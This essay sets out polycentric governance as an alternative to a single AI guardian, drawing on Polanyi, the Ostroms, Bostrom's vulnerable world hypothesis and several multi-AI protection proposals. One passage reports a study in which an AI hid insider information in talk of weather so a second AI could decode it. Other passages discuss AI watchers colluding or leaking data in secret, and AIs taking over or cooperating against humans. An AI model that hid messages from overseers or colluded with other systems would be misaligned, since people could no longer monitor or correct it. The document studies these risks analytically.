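# Polycentric governance and the protection of humanity with advanced AI

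## What polycentric governance is and what it is being asked to do

Polycentric governance is a system in which many formally independent decision-making centers have overlapping responsibilities and adjust to one another under rules they all accept. A center can be a city council, a court, a regulator, a company or a state, and no center commands all the others. Political scientists developed the idea in the 1960s to explain how American metropolitan areas functioned with dozens of separate governments, and later used it to study fisheries, irrigation systems and climate policy.

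The idea is now being considered for a much harder problem. Advanced technology may give small groups, or states racing each other, the means to cause a catastrophe, and AI may supply both new threats and new defenses. One response would be to put a single, very powerful protector in charge of everyone's safety. Another would be to spread the work over many centers, including human institutions and protective AI systems, whose task is to detect, prevent or respond to threats to humanity. Nobody has built such a polycentric arrangement. The theory behind it comes from decades of work on human institutions, but the problem it would have to solve is described in a different literature, on risks to civilization as a whole, which relies heavily on thought experiments.

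### Where the idea comes from

Michael Polanyi, a chemist who turned to philosophy, developed the idea in essays that he collected in 1951 as *The Logic of Liberty*. He modeled it on science, and Aligica and Tarko (2012) retrace his reasoning in *Polycentricity*. Scientists choose their own problems and methods, but their efforts mostly stay coordinated because they share an ideal, the truth, and respond to one another's results. No authority could steer them to the truth, since nobody knows beforehand what it will turn out to be. They progress by trial and error, and do best when the person most competent to take each step decides on that step. If one director controlled the whole group, its joint performance would shrink to what that person could manage. Polanyi used the same reasoning against central economic planning, arguing that a planner cannot know what people want until they act,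 and could not gather all the facts about production anyway.

Polanyi also compared this kind of coordination to a frame of jointed bars with a weight hung from it. Every joint shifts and affects the others, and if the frame is large enough, nobody can calculate the result exactly. Club Troppo's *Markets as 'causal spread'* (2020), a blog essay, quotes his method for approximating it, which is to solve for one joint at a time while treating the others as fixed. Each round brings the answer closer, and no step requires a view of the whole frame. This is mutual adjustment, in which centers change their conduct in response to one another without orders from above. The comparison assumes that every joint follows the same mechanics, so it leaves out a center that tries to sabotage the others.

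P2P Foundation's *Michael Polanyi on Self-Organization and Polycentricity* summarizes a 1948 essay in which Polanyi compared a chain of command with a group whose members adjust to each other directly. A superior can direct only so many subordinates, a limit managers call the span of control, so the chain of command does worse by comparison when many people have to coordinate.

Polanyi did not apply the idea to government itself. Vincent Ostrom (1972), in *Polycentricity*, reads him as assuming that some small group must hold ultimate authority and maintain the framework within which scientists, traders and judges can act independently. If that were right, every polycentric order would depend on a ruler outside it, and a polycentric defense of humanity would need a single guardian. In much of his work, Ostrom tried to show that this assumption is wrong.

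That work began with city government. In the 1950s, many reformers objected to the overlapping counties, towns, school boards and water districts in American metropolitan areas. They usually proposed merging them into one metropolitan authority, which the literature nicknamed "Gargantua". *The Organization of Government in Metropolitan Areas* (Ostrom, Tiebout and Warren, 1961) summarized their complaint as "too many governments and not enough government", and argued in reply that different public services work best at different scales. Police on patrol need to know a neighborhood, while a water system may have to cover a whole river basin, so a single government will be the wrong size for many of its tasks. Overlap is not necessarily wasteful either. Vincent Ostrom later gave the example of the FBI, which does not simply duplicate the work of state and local police.

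In a footnote to their 1961 paper, Ostrom and colleagues wrote that the concept applies equally to the regional administration of international affairs, so it had this wider scope from the start. In another footnote, they conceded that competition and collaboration among governments can also do harm, and may then require some form of central decision-making for the whole area.

Elinor Ostrom, Vincent's wife and colleague, extended the research from city services to the commons and shared the 2009 Nobel prize in economics. She studied common-pool resources, such as fisheries and groundwater basins, where it is hard to keep people out and each person's use leaves less for others. She found that communities can often manage these resources themselves under certain conditions, which she summarized in a list of design principles. She also concluded that their self-government was likely to last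 only within a wider polycentric system with several levels and several ways to settle conflicts.

Most protection against catastrophe is a public good. As with a commons, it is hard to exclude anyone, but one person's benefit takes nothing from anyone else's. If somebody prevents a pandemic, everybody is spared it, including those who contributed nothing. People are therefore tempted to leave prevention to others, which economists call free riding. Villagers can see who took too many fish, but it is much harder to see who did too little to prevent a war that never happened, so Elinor Ostrom's results for the commons do not automatically apply.

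### What counts as polycentric

After more than two decades of work alongside the Ostroms, McGinnis (2016) called polycentricity "almost impossible to define precisely" in *Polycentricity in Global Governance*. Definitions still became stricter over time, and the requirements they added matter more than the core they share.

In 1961, Ostrom, Tiebout and Warren defined polycentric governance, at its core, as having many centers of decision-making that are formally independent of each other. They thought one had to find out case by case whether these centers also form a system. The centers do so to the extent that they take each other into account when they compete, make contracts and cooperate, or turn to central mechanisms to resolve their conflicts, so that their behavior becomes consistent and predictable.

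By 1972 Vincent Ostrom admitted that the 1961 paper had seriously neglected rules. He now defined a polycentric order as one in which many elements, each acting independently, can adjust to one another *within a general system of rules*. He also made the control of force part of the definition. In a monocentric system, a single office or body makes, enforces and changes the law and has the final monopoly on legitimate coercion. In a polycentric system, many bodies hold limited and fairly autonomous powers to do these things, and none has that monopoly.

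Forty years later Aligica and Tarko divided the concept into three components: many centers of decision-making, a single system of rules (enforced by institutions or by culture), and an order that emerges as the centers' different ideas and methods compete. In that competition, centers try things, others copy or reject them, and a pattern forms that nobody designed as a whole and that can be bad. Tarko (2015), in *Polycentric Governance*, calls a spontaneous order polycentric only if it is productive, with common rules that limit free riding and the harm that centers do to others.

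These components work as a test. A ministry with regional offices is a decentralized hierarchy and fails the test even if the offices have wide discretion, because the ministry gave them their authority and can take it back. A region full of towns that ignore one another has many centers but almost no mutual adjustment, so it is merely fragmented. A balance of power is the hardest case to distinguish. Two armed rivals constantly adjust to each other, each building missiles in response to the other's, and the result can be stable for decades. But they form a polycentric order only if rules that both regard as binding also restrain them, and not just fear. Aligica and Tarko apply the same condition to anarchy, counting a society without a monopoly of force as polycentric only if its members accept a functioning set of rules.

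To find out which features a polycentric system needs, the two authors compared science, free markets, common law, constitutional democracy and municipal government. They found three features in all five. Centers act on their differing ideas as well as voicing them, lower-level centers make operational decisions without waiting for a higher level, and the people who live under the rules find them useful. Everything else can vary, such as whether each center has its own territory or whether anyone may join, and by their count the variations allow 288 possible types.

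Real systems are also mixed. A mostly monocentric state can contain polycentric parts, and vice versa. McGinnis therefore describes a progression with three stages. In fragmented governance, there are merely many authorities. In the "proto-polycentric" stage, they adjust to one another. In polycentric governance proper, an overall order emerges and services run efficiently at every scale. He judges that present global governance falls well short of the Ostroms' vision. So the world's many states, companies and agencies are at the first stage, or at best the second, and are not yet a polycentric defense.

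### The case for a strong protector

The best-known statement of the security problem is *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial) or some shade of gray. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it.

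His main illustration concerns the physicist Leo Szilard, who thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. A bomb turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult and expensive to make. If it had needed only a sheet of glass, a piece of metal and a battery, governments could have tried to suppress the discovery and confiscate the materials, but other physicists would have repeated the discovery and some glass and batteries would have remained everywhere. An extortionist, a fanatic or someone who was merely curious would have destroyed a city, and then others would have done the same. Humanity avoided this because the materials for a bomb happened to be hard to make, not because of good policy.

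The vulnerable world hypothesis holds that if technological development continues, it will at some point reach capabilities that make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless civilization sufficiently leaves what Bostrom calls the semi-anarchic default condition. That condition has three features:

- States have limited capacity for preventive policing. They cannot reliably stop every individual or small group from doing something that nearly everyone condemns.
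- The world has limited capacity for global governance. No reliable mechanism solves coordination problems between states when vital security interests are at stake.
- Motives vary widely. Many actors follow their own interest, and a few, whom Bostrom calls the apocalyptic residual, would destroy civilization even at high cost to themselves.

Devastation here means something at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global GDP that lasts over a decade. This is short of extinction, but a 15 percent death toll would be more than double the share of the population killed by both world wars and the Spanish flu combined.

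Bostrom calls the hypothesis an open question and says only that it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. The part of his argument that bears on governance is about what would protect people if there is a black ball in the urn.

Bostrom considers the milder remedies and finds that none of them works in every case. Secrecy fails because others will rediscover the knowledge, control of materials fails if the ingredients are ordinary, and deterrence does not work on people who accept their own destruction. Reducing the number of such people, the "apocalyptic residual", helps surprisingly little. Bostrom estimates that halving it would cut the risk from easy mass destruction by perhaps 5 or 10 percent, because nobody knows even roughly whether a future technology would require one destroyer, a thousand or a million. Halving a number lowers it by about 0.3 of an order of magnitude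 (log₁₀ 2 ≈ 0.30). If the required number is equally likely to fall anywhere across three to six orders of magnitude, the halving averts disaster only when the required number falls within that 0.3. The chance of that is 10 percent for three orders of magnitude (0.30/3) and 5 percent for six (0.30/6).

That leaves the two governance gaps. To stop individuals, states would need preventive policing of extreme reliability. Bostrom sketches a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a device with cameras and microphones, AI software classifies what the wearer is doing, and officers step in when something looks suspicious. At about $140 per person a year, he reckons, the whole thing would cost less than 1 percent of world GDP. Surveillance within borders does nothing, however, about states that have strong reasons to strike first or to ignore an agreement. For those he thinks the world needs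 global governance that can settle the gravest disputes and make the settlement stick. Some threats require both, since one state that declines to police a technology able to cause a global pandemic endangers everybody else. (His full typology of vulnerabilities sorts the threats in more detail.)

Bostrom doubts that the world could wait to act until a threat comes into view. All sides acknowledged the nuclear danger for decades, yet this led to only limited disarmament, and a dangerous discovery might leave hours or days to respond.

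Bostrom concludes that only large changes in policing and global governance would give civilization a *general* ability to withstand black balls. He grants that narrower measures, such as closer oversight of biological laboratories and DNA synthesis, would cover some of the scenarios. A polycentric arrangement that handled most threats but not the very worst would therefore be worth having, but it would not answer his argument because it would not provide that general ability.

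### The single guardian

One way to close both gaps is to put somebody in charge. Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, uses "singleton" to mean a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. A singleton can prevent any internal or external threat to its existence and supremacy, and can effectively control the major features of its domain. It could be a world dictatorship, a democratic world republic, or a friendly superintelligent machine that nothing else could threaten or thwart. A single guardian is a singleton of this last kind, in which one AI system, or whoever commands it, protects everyone.

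A singleton is appealing because it could end arms races, which are costly even without a war, and could keep any one group from using a technological lead to exploit the rest. It need not feel oppressive, since Bostrom imagines a superintelligence that enforces a few background conditions, such as basic security, and is otherwise almost undetectable in daily life. With such a system, there would be no long negotiations between states and no holdouts.

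The fear is that the guardian could be wrong when "all the eggs are in one basket," as Bostrom puts it. States go bad too, but other states limit the damage. A failing state may lose ground to its competitors, its people may emigrate, foreign inventions may arrive, other governments may intervene, and better-run societies nearby may show reformers what is possible. A bad singleton would face none of these checks, and surveillance and control of minds might even make it permanently stable. Fourteen years later, writing in favor of stronger global governance, Bostrom repeated the worry that a world government would be a single point of failure, which a pernicious ideology or interest group might capture permanently.

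Vincent Ostrom had reached a similar conclusion from constitutional theory. Thomas Hobbes argued that whoever holds the sole power to make and enforce law stands above it, since nobody else can enforce it against them. Ostrom agreed, and concluded that people who want rules that bind their rulers must divide authority among bodies that can veto one another. He also doubted that a single authority could work well even with good intentions, because people at the top have limited knowledge and become overloaded, and subordinates shade their reports to please them. A superintelligent guardian might be less overloaded, but Hobbes's problem would remain because nobody else could hold the guardian to its promises.

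### Whether there is a third arrangement

The Ostroms built their theory for police patrols, water supply and shared resources, not for extinction risks. In those areas, a bad decision by one town mostly hurts that town, and its neighbors learn from it. Polanyi's whole case depends on trial and error, which requires people to survive the errors.

Other parts of the theory also fit badly. A polycentric order needs participants who find its rules useful, and the apocalyptic residual by definition does not. Aligica and Tarko list features that bring such an order closer to breaking down into rule by one authority or violent chaos. These include restricted exit, secret information and a shared goal. A shared goal is a risk because an order that depends on one dissolves if people stop believing in it. A system for protecting humanity would probably have all three features, since nobody can currently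 leave the planet for good, some knowledge is too dangerous to publish, and survival is a shared goal.

Bostrom expects competition, emigration and the example of better neighbors to vanish as safeguards under a bad singleton. Polycentric theorists rely on much the same safeguards. Elinor Ostrom thought that opportunists could take over any institution, and she did not suppose that many centers would behave better than one. But she thought that several centers of power at different scales leave people more chances to correct the result. A single guardian lacks these extra chances.

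Bostrom's argument does not strictly require one guardian either. It calls for certain capacities, and he allows that either a dominant power or strong multilateral institutions might hold them. He also suggests a polycentric safeguard, a surveillance system that could not operate unless several independent parties gave permission. His notion of a singleton is broad. It could contain many different independent agents, and a moral code that enforced itself worldwide would count as a singleton if it produced coordinated, goal-directed behavior at the level of world society. Shared rules that grew strong enough might therefore turn a polycentric order into a singleton by his definition, without anyone seizing power. The difference that matters for safety is whether some agency at the top can block every challenge to its supremacy.

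It is an open question whether many decision-making centers, human and AI, could together stop an actor determined to cause destruction and hold states to their agreements, while ensuring that the other centers could still correct each one.

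## Proposals for protection by many AI systems

Most writers who have sketched a defense by many AI systems call it "multipolar" or "decentralized", not polycentric. A multipolar world has several strong powers, whether or not any rules bind them, so a multipolar proposal can leave out the shared rules that Vincent Ostrom came to consider essential. De Cruz (2025) uses the word "polycentric" in *Polycentric Governance of Sentient Artificial General Intelligence*, a preprint that has not been peer reviewed. It draws on Elinor Ostrom's work, but it is more about how humans and AI could work together safely and what rights AI should have than about how to organize a defense.

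The proposals differ in who the centers are, what they may do and what rules bind them. Most proposals lack at least one of the three components of polycentricity: many centers, a single system of rules and an emergent order.

### Watchers that distrust one another

In Foresight Institute's *Welcome New Players*, the AI chapter of their book *Gaming the Future*, Allison Duettmann, Mark Miller and Christine Peterson argue that civilization is already a superintelligence. It combines the knowledge of many people and institutions to solve problems that none of them could solve alone. They consider it broadly aligned with human interests because it relies increasingly on voluntary exchange, which people enter when they expect to gain. They therefore propose that new AI systems join civilization as further participants. In their view, an AI that wants more resources is harmless as long as it can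 get them only by offering others something in return.

A lot depends on that "only". The three authors grant that voluntary exchange may break down if one participant grows nearly as large as the rest of the world combined, and that AI may come to do everything better than humans. They reply by appealing to comparative advantage, the economic principle that even a party that is better at everything gains by specializing and trading for the rest. But this shows only that trade would be worthwhile. A much stronger party might still find it easier to take what it wants, so something has to prevent it from succeeding.

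*Defend Against Physical Threats*, an earlier chapter of the Foresight Institute's book, proposes an "active shield", a network of sensors that detect attacks and automated machines that stop them. The sensors would watch for dangerous uses of biotechnology, nanotechnology and robots. They would encrypt what they collect, and people would see it only if it met criteria that all parties had agreed on beforehand. The chapter borrows a comparison with bomb-sniffing dogs, which react to explosives and reveal nothing else about a bag.

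Several parties would each deploy part of this shield, and the parts would watch each other as well as everyone else. If one part used force illegitimately, the others would combine to shut it down. No single part has to be trustworthy, as the design only requires the honest parts to be stronger together than the rogue one.

The centers here are states and any other owners of parts of the shield. Their sweeping powers let them watch almost everything, use force on an agreed signal and overpower one another. The rules that bind them are the agreed criteria and the open-source code that implements those criteria.

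Mutual policing of this kind works best against open violence, which the other watchers can see. It works much less well against a watcher that secretly passes on what its sensors have collected, and the authors count this among the hardest parts of the design. Sensors can also supply false evidence, and AI watchers might coordinate in ways that humans miss. The authors describe a study in which de Witt and colleagues gave an AI bad inside news about Microsoft, told it not to disclose the news, and allowed it to talk about the weather. When asked about the stock, the AI mentioned clouds on the horizon, and a second AI worked out what that meant. The study shows that AI systems can hide messages from people in a setting that invites it, but it does not show that protective systems would choose to do so.

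This proposal's missing component is shared rules. The authors describe what the rules should achieve, but today's military powers have not agreed to them, and they admit that the United States and China would have to give up considerable power. They also recall a discouraging precedent in ThinThread, a prototype that William Binney built while he was a senior official at the US National Security Agency. It kept data on individuals encrypted unless a judge found probable cause, but the program ended, and a system without those protections eventually replaced it.

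Another difficulty is that seL4, the proposal's favorite technical model, looks more like a ruler with very limited powers than like a political order without a ruler. seL4 is an operating-system kernel, the core program that controls what other programs may do. It gives each component only the access that someone has explicitly granted it, so a break-in at one component doesn't expose the rest. The proposal treats this as a picture of specialists cooperating under simple rules. However, all the components depend on one kernel to enforce those rules, and none of them can overrule it.

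### The first-strike argument

Duettmann, Miller and Peterson also argue against a single guardian on grounds that would apply even if the guardian were benevolent. Several countries have armed forces that could start a ruinous war. If one of them comes to believe that a rival, or a rival's AI, will soon be able to take over the world, it has reason to attack while it still can, with or without nuclear weapons. The danger exists even if nobody can build such an AI, as long as a nuclear power thinks somebody is about to. They conclude that a credible prospect of takeover is itself an existential risk, and that the world must keep takeover from becoming plausible.

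*The Singleton Paradox*, an article published by Marine Corps University, also says that an AI singleton might free humanity from war or set off a catastrophic one between those who have a singleton and those still trying to build one.

The strength of the argument depends on whether the threatened state would notice the rival project in time, believe that an attack would stop it, and judge the resulting war to be less bad than the takeover. Fear of a rival's future weapon has not always led to war. The United States did not attack the Soviet nuclear program in the late 1940s, when it alone had the bomb. But it stood to lose a monopoly, whereas a state facing an AI takeover would expect to lose its independence permanently. The argument is best read as a reason why the path to a single guardian could be deadly, not as an estimate of how likely that is.

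It also counts against the authors' own shield. A country that could deploy the restrained version could just as well deploy one without restraints, and working out the design in advance increases the danger because each side then fears that the other will build it first. The authors want all parties to deploy at the same moment, but they concede that they "have no simple answer" to the danger that one side deploys early. They also say they greatly fear that the shield would itself amount to a permanent military takeover.

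*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, starts from a similar fear. But it relies on a limited preemptive attack, or the threat of one, to keep the peace, while *Gaming the Future* treats preemptive attack as the catastrophe to avoid. The proposal is called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. A state that sees a rival making a bid for dominance through AI would sabotage the project, starting with covert cyberattacks and going as far as physical strikes on data centers if necessary. Each state would hold back because it would expect to lose whatever it built.

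In this scheme the centers are a few powerful states that can spy on and damage each other's projects. They constantly adjust to one another but mostly lack shared rules, so the scheme is closer to a balance of power than to a polycentric order. Hendrycks and his co-authors propose ways to make it safer, such as a clear understanding of how a conflict would escalate, data centers built far from cities, and inspections. These measures would be the beginnings of shared rules if the states regarded them as binding. Even then, deterrence would restrain only states that have something to lose. It would not restrain a small group that wants a catastrophe, so Hendrycks and his co-authors also propose keeping dangerous AI capabilities from such groups.

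### The case for and against many AIs

*Multipolar AI is Underrated*, an essay connected with the Foresight Institute, compares the dangers of one dominant AI with those of many. If there are many, dangerous capabilities in biology and hacking spread to more people, any one AI might try to take over at any time, and everyone may get stuck in a bad situation that no party can leave on its own. Another argument for acting alone is that the United States could use its lead, which it may soon lose, to spread Enlightenment values worldwide.

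The list of dangers from a single AI project is longer. Such a project could permanently lock in the wrong values, stagnate as large institutions do, attract ruthless people to the top, and give attackers a single target. It would also test its AI for deception less thoroughly than many outsiders would. The first-strike danger is also on this list.

The essay claims only that futures with many AIs deserve more study, not that the side with the longer list is right. That claim seems right. The item on historical precedents, which associates concentrated power with totalitarianism and genocide, is among the weakest because its examples are all states that had neighbors and rivals, and there has never been a world singleton to examine. On the other side, the spread of dangerous capabilities is the hardest item to answer, because it is Bostrom's problem of the apocalyptic residual with more people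 able to act.

The essay suggests that AI assistants could address these coordination failures by searching for possible agreements and negotiating them with little effort. If their code were open, each could also check in advance what another would do. *Gaming the Future* cites research by Critch and colleagues suggesting that agents able to read each other's code might cooperate where agents without that ability would not. This could make treaties easier to keep, but only among parties that want them. The book also warns that AIs might use the same ability to cooperate against humans.

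### Services, defensive tools and shared resources

The AI systems providing protection would not have to be independent minds. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019), a technical report, describes advanced AI as a growing collection of services, each of which performs a task, such as translation, engineering design or developing new services. Together, these services could eventually do everything people imagine a superintelligence doing, without a single general agent pursuing its own goals. Drexler argues that this model allows competition and adversarial checks, and that people can readily prevent collusion among superintelligent advisers. He also says that services could empower bad actors and make dangerous agents easier to build, and that the model reduces the control problem but does not solve it.

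The model leaves out the first component of polycentric governance, centers with their own authority. A service only carries out an assigned task, so the centers are whoever commissions and runs the services, and a thousand services may all belong to one company or one army. The division into tasks also does not include rules for what those owners may do to each other. Another objection is commercial, because someone who wants to make money may find it convenient to give one general agent an open-ended goal and leave it alone.

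In *My techno-optimism* (2023), Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the blockchain platform Ethereum, proposed "d/acc", or defensive acceleration, a program to speed up technologies that favor defense over attack, especially those that don't rely on a central authority to decide who is good. His examples include cleaner indoor air, early detection of outbreaks and more secure software. The centers are the companies, researchers, households and others who build and adopt these technologies. The program is easy to start because they can act within existing law and need no new common rules. But it leaves out the second component, and no center has to respond when another's defense fails.

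Buterin came closer to a polycentric design in 2025, when he discussed an emergency brake for AI. Industrial AI chips would stop working unless three international bodies approved their continued operation every week. An approval would cover all chips or none, so no body could exempt a favored country. This design has several centers with real power and one strict rule, though the centers can only grant or withhold approval.

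In *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, the physicist and writer Michael Nielsen (2024) asks whether science will discover "recipes for ruin", cheap and simple instructions that would let an ordinary small group do catastrophic damage. He thinks it probably will under present institutions, and that superintelligence would hasten the discovery. But whether something is a recipe for ruin also depends on its surroundings and on the order in which technologies are invented. A missile shield, for instance, does more good if it exists before many countries have long-range missiles. This supports Buterin's program for most dangers. For what Nielsen calls dominant recipes, which are extremely hard to defend against in any surroundings, it may be necessary to stop the research that leads to them.

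Nielsen also thinks people worry too narrowly about whether an AI will go rogue. The basic issue for him is how much power a system gives its user or itself, since a perfectly obedient superintelligence would be very dangerous in the service of a doomsday cult. This is a condition that every polycentric arrangement has to meet, though it isn't such an arrangement itself. Ten obedient protective AI systems with ten different owners would have no single master, but each owner might still be able to ruin everyone.

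Some AI projects already have both members and rules. In *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence*, Garrido-Merchán (2026) classifies arrangements in which a community pools data, computing power, models, knowledge or energy and governs them under its own rules, instead of leaving them to a single owner or a regulator. He finds ten recurring types, including data cooperatives, public computing programs and groups that build openly available models. In a health consortium, for example, each hospital trains a shared model on its own patient records and passes on only the resulting changes to the model, so the hospitals can learn from one another without handing over the records.

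The centers in these arrangements are the members and the bodies they set up. They may contribute to a resource, use it and, in many cases, help decide its rules. Garrido-Merchán judges the arrangements especially weak on penalties, since a consortium can usually do little to a member that submits corrupted changes except expel it. He also finds that a community that controls only one resource remains vulnerable, since a cooperative with excellent data may still depend on computing power that a few companies own. His ratings are his own reading of published evidence, and he presents them as a map, not a measurement. For the purpose of protecting humanity, the arrangements lack one system of rules across the separate projects. Their purpose is also different, since they share resources among willing members and have no power over an outsider who wants to do harm.

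### A hypothetical disease watch

A system less ambitious than the active shield would be easier to imagine and test. Foresight Institute mentions a suggestion by the writer Robert Reid that scientists around the world, each familiar with local patterns of disease, could maintain something like an open weather map of dangerous pathogens. Several states, companies and an international health body could build an AI version to watch for outbreaks of engineered disease. They would share alerts and prepare countermeasures together, but different centers would do each part of the work.

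| Task | Center | What it may do | What it may not do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | National monitoring agencies and data companies, each with its own AI system | Search its own data and send alerts to all members | Order a response or demand other members' raw records |
| Verification | The international health body, with its own AI system and access to independent laboratories | Confirm or reject an alert and publish its reasons | Suppress an alert or impose measures on a country |
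| Response | National health ministries and the manufacturers they hire, with AI systems for planning and design | Prepare countermeasures and use them at home | Act in another country without its consent |
| Review | A panel that the members' courts and audit offices appoint, with its own AI system for reading records | Inspect every center's records and order corrections | Run any of the other three tasks |

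Say a company's system detects the same unusual illness in clinics in two cities. It sends the alert to every member at once, so that nobody can suppress it. Other systems search their own data for the same pattern, and the international body arranges independent tests. Meanwhile, the ministries may take easily reversible precautions at home, and manufacturers may begin preparing. If the body confirms the outbreak, each ministry decides what to do in its own country. Afterward, the review panel examines what happened, including any system that missed the signs.

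The shared rules would say what counts as an alert, who must receive it and what each center must record. They would also bar companies that sell countermeasures from running detection systems, because those companies would profit from false alarms. Over time the centers would adjust to each other, for example by copying a detection method that worked or by giving less weight to a member that keeps raising false alarms. The watch therefore has all three components on paper, but nobody can know without running it whether an order would emerge. Several detectors would also add little if they all had the same blind spot.

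None of the centers may use force against another, which makes the watch much less frightening than the active shield but also much weaker. In some countries, the monitoring agency and the health ministry could be separate in name only, because one government controls both. If a member state created the disease, its own agency would presumably not report it, and the other members would have to detect the outbreak in data that state doesn't control.

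## Which threats many centers can stop

The disease watch would have to do two jobs: notice outbreaks and keep engineered pathogens from escaping. Only one detector has to pick up the signs of an outbreak, so each additional detector helps. But to prevent an escape, every laboratory that handles the pathogen has to be secure, so each additional laboratory adds a way for it to get out. How well many centers can protect people therefore depends on how their separate efforts combine.

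### How separate efforts combine

Economists used to treat the supply of a public good as a summation problem, in which everyone's contributions add up. In 1983 Jack Hirshleifer added other possibilities. He illustrated the weakest-link problem with Anarchia, an imaginary low-lying island where each citizen builds the dike on their own land. The sea gets in wherever the dike is weakest, so everyone is only as safe as the least careful citizen makes them. In a best-shot problem, any one party's success solves the problem for all, as when several crews shoot at one incoming missile.

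*From weakest-link to best-shot* (Hirshleifer, 1985), a short correction to that paper, gives the weakest-link formula as X = min xᵢ, where X is the amount of the good available to everyone and xᵢ is what member i contributes. The other two cases replace the minimum with a sum or a maximum. To turn contributions into odds, suppose n centers each succeed with probability p, and one center's failure doesn't make another's more likely.

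| Problem | Protection available to all | Chance that the group succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Summation | X = x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ | Depends on how many successes are enough |
| Weakest link | X = min xᵢ | pⁿ |
| Best shot | X = max xᵢ | 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ |

If preventing a catastrophe requires each of 100 jurisdictions to stop it from starting on its territory, and each has a 0.99 chance of doing so, the chance that all of them succeed is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37. Even a world of very competent governments would therefore probably suffer the catastrophe. To raise the joint chance to 0.99, each jurisdiction would need a chance of about 0.9999. If 0.99 is each jurisdiction's chance of success for one year, the chance that all 100 succeed for a decade is about 0.00004.

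When one success is enough, mediocre centers are likely to succeed as a group. Ten laboratories, each with a 0.3 chance of finding a cure, have a 0.97 chance that at least one finds it. Many real problems fall between needing one success and needing every center to succeed. If the world can survive as long as at least 95 of the 100 jurisdictions hold, its chance of survival is above 0.999, compared with 0.37 for the same governments when all 100 must hold.

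Adding centers makes weakest-link problems harder to solve, but ordinary selfishness is less of an obstacle in them than one might expect. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, had people contribute in sequence and found the least free riding in weakest-link problems and the most in best-shot problems, as theory predicts. Someone who neglects their part of a dike gets flooded too, while someone who could develop a cure may hope that somebody else will pay for it.

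This is only partly reassuring, because it applies to people who want the dike to hold and can build their part of it. Members of the apocalyptic residual want it to break, and a government that has lost control of its territory cannot build its part even if it wants to.

### Asteroids, vaccines, emissions and weapons

The economist Scott Barrett applied these distinctions to public goods that benefit the whole world. In his example of a best-shot problem, astronomers learn that a massive asteroid will hit the Earth in 25 years. According to *Why We Need to Focus on Global Public Goods*, a short commentary in *Resources*, he reasons that deflecting the asteroid takes only one successful project, and that a single country would gain enough from survival to pay for it alone. A reviewer of Barrett's book *Why Cooperate?* was less confident about such goods in general, because leaders would rather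 leave the cost to other countries that can afford it. Barrett's optimism seems right when the impact is certain and fatal, but weaker when the asteroid will probably miss, because waiting for another country to act then looks cheaper.

A best-shot solution can also create a new problem. Jebari and Adler (2025), in *The Time of Perils and a World System of Governance*, recall the astronomer Carl Sagan's warning that an asteroid deflection system could raise the risk of extinction without global institutions to build trust. Whoever can push an asteroid away from the Earth might also be able to push one toward it. So although one country can build the system alone, preventing its misuse depends on the restraint of every country that has one.

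Developing a vaccine is also a best-shot problem, because one working formula can serve everyone. But using the vaccine to eradicate a disease is a weakest-link problem. Smallpox was killing over a million people a year when the eradication campaign began, and the last case of natural transmission occurred in Somalia in 1977. If health workers had not isolated that patient and vaccinated his contacts, the disease could have spread again. Somalia's government fell in 1991, and Barrett doubts that the world could have eradicated smallpox after that.

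Cutting greenhouse gas emissions is a summation problem because the atmosphere responds to total emissions. No single country's refusal ruins the effort, but each country is tempted to leave the cuts to others, and this temptation has shaped climate agreements throughout their history.

Controlling mass-destruction technology involves more than one kind of problem. AI Impacts (2016), in an essay that reprints Barrett's classification, lists securing nuclear materials as a weakest-link problem. It puts non-proliferation and the non-use of nuclear weapons in another category, mutual restraint, where countries provide the good by *not* doing something. Mutual restraint follows the weakest-link formula if a single violation is ruinous, but otherwise it can withstand some violations. The world has survived repeated failures to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, which nine states now have, but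 it might not survive one release of a sufficiently deadly pathogen.

The same essay applies the scheme to AI far beyond human ability. It treats the technical work of making such a system safe as a best-shot problem, and preventing a country from seizing the benefits for itself as a problem of mutual restraint. The essay assumes that governments lead the development. Companies lead it today, but the distinction between the two problems still matters. One laboratory could discover a safety method for everyone, but the method would protect people only if every developer able to build a dangerous system used it.

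### Bostrom's four types of vulnerability

Bostrom sorts possible black balls into four types by why they would lead to devastation. A group of centers would have to respond very differently to each type, and a single authority would not always do better.

In a **Type-1 ("easy nukes")** vulnerability, a technology is so destructive and easy to use that the apocalyptic residual would almost certainly devastate civilization with it. Such a technology can make moderate harm extremely easy or extreme harm moderately easy, and these pose different problems for governance by many centers.

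In the original scenario, an individual can destroy one city, so devastation would take hundreds of attackers, who need not know of each other. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million would be undeterrable, which is at least 8,000 people worldwide. If the centers together stopped 99 percent of them, 80 would get through. At five million dead per city, they would kill about 5 percent of humanity, which is horrifying but well below the 15 percent that Bostrom counts as devastation, though the economic collapse might still qualify. Each attack that a center prevents saves a city regardless of what happens elsewhere. Many centers could therefore greatly reduce the damage, though they could not keep people safe.

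Bostrom compares two hypothetical weapons, each of which a team of five semi-skilled people could build in a year. If the weapon is one bulky nuclear device of a few kilotons, most cities would probably escape. He expects civilization to fall within a few years if it is a pathogen that can kill billions. The pathogen is a pure weakest-link case because a release at a single point is enough. At least two real groups, the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo and Al-Qaeda, have tried to get both biological and nuclear weapons.

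In a **Type-2a ("safe first strike")** threat, powerful actors can devastate civilization and have an incentive to do it. There are few centers, perhaps two superpowers, and in a crisis their failures are not independent. If one side begins to doubt the other's restraint, it has more reason to strike first, which gives the other side more reason to doubt. The weakest-link formula assumes independent failures, so the lower risk it gives for a small number of centers is not reliable in a crisis.

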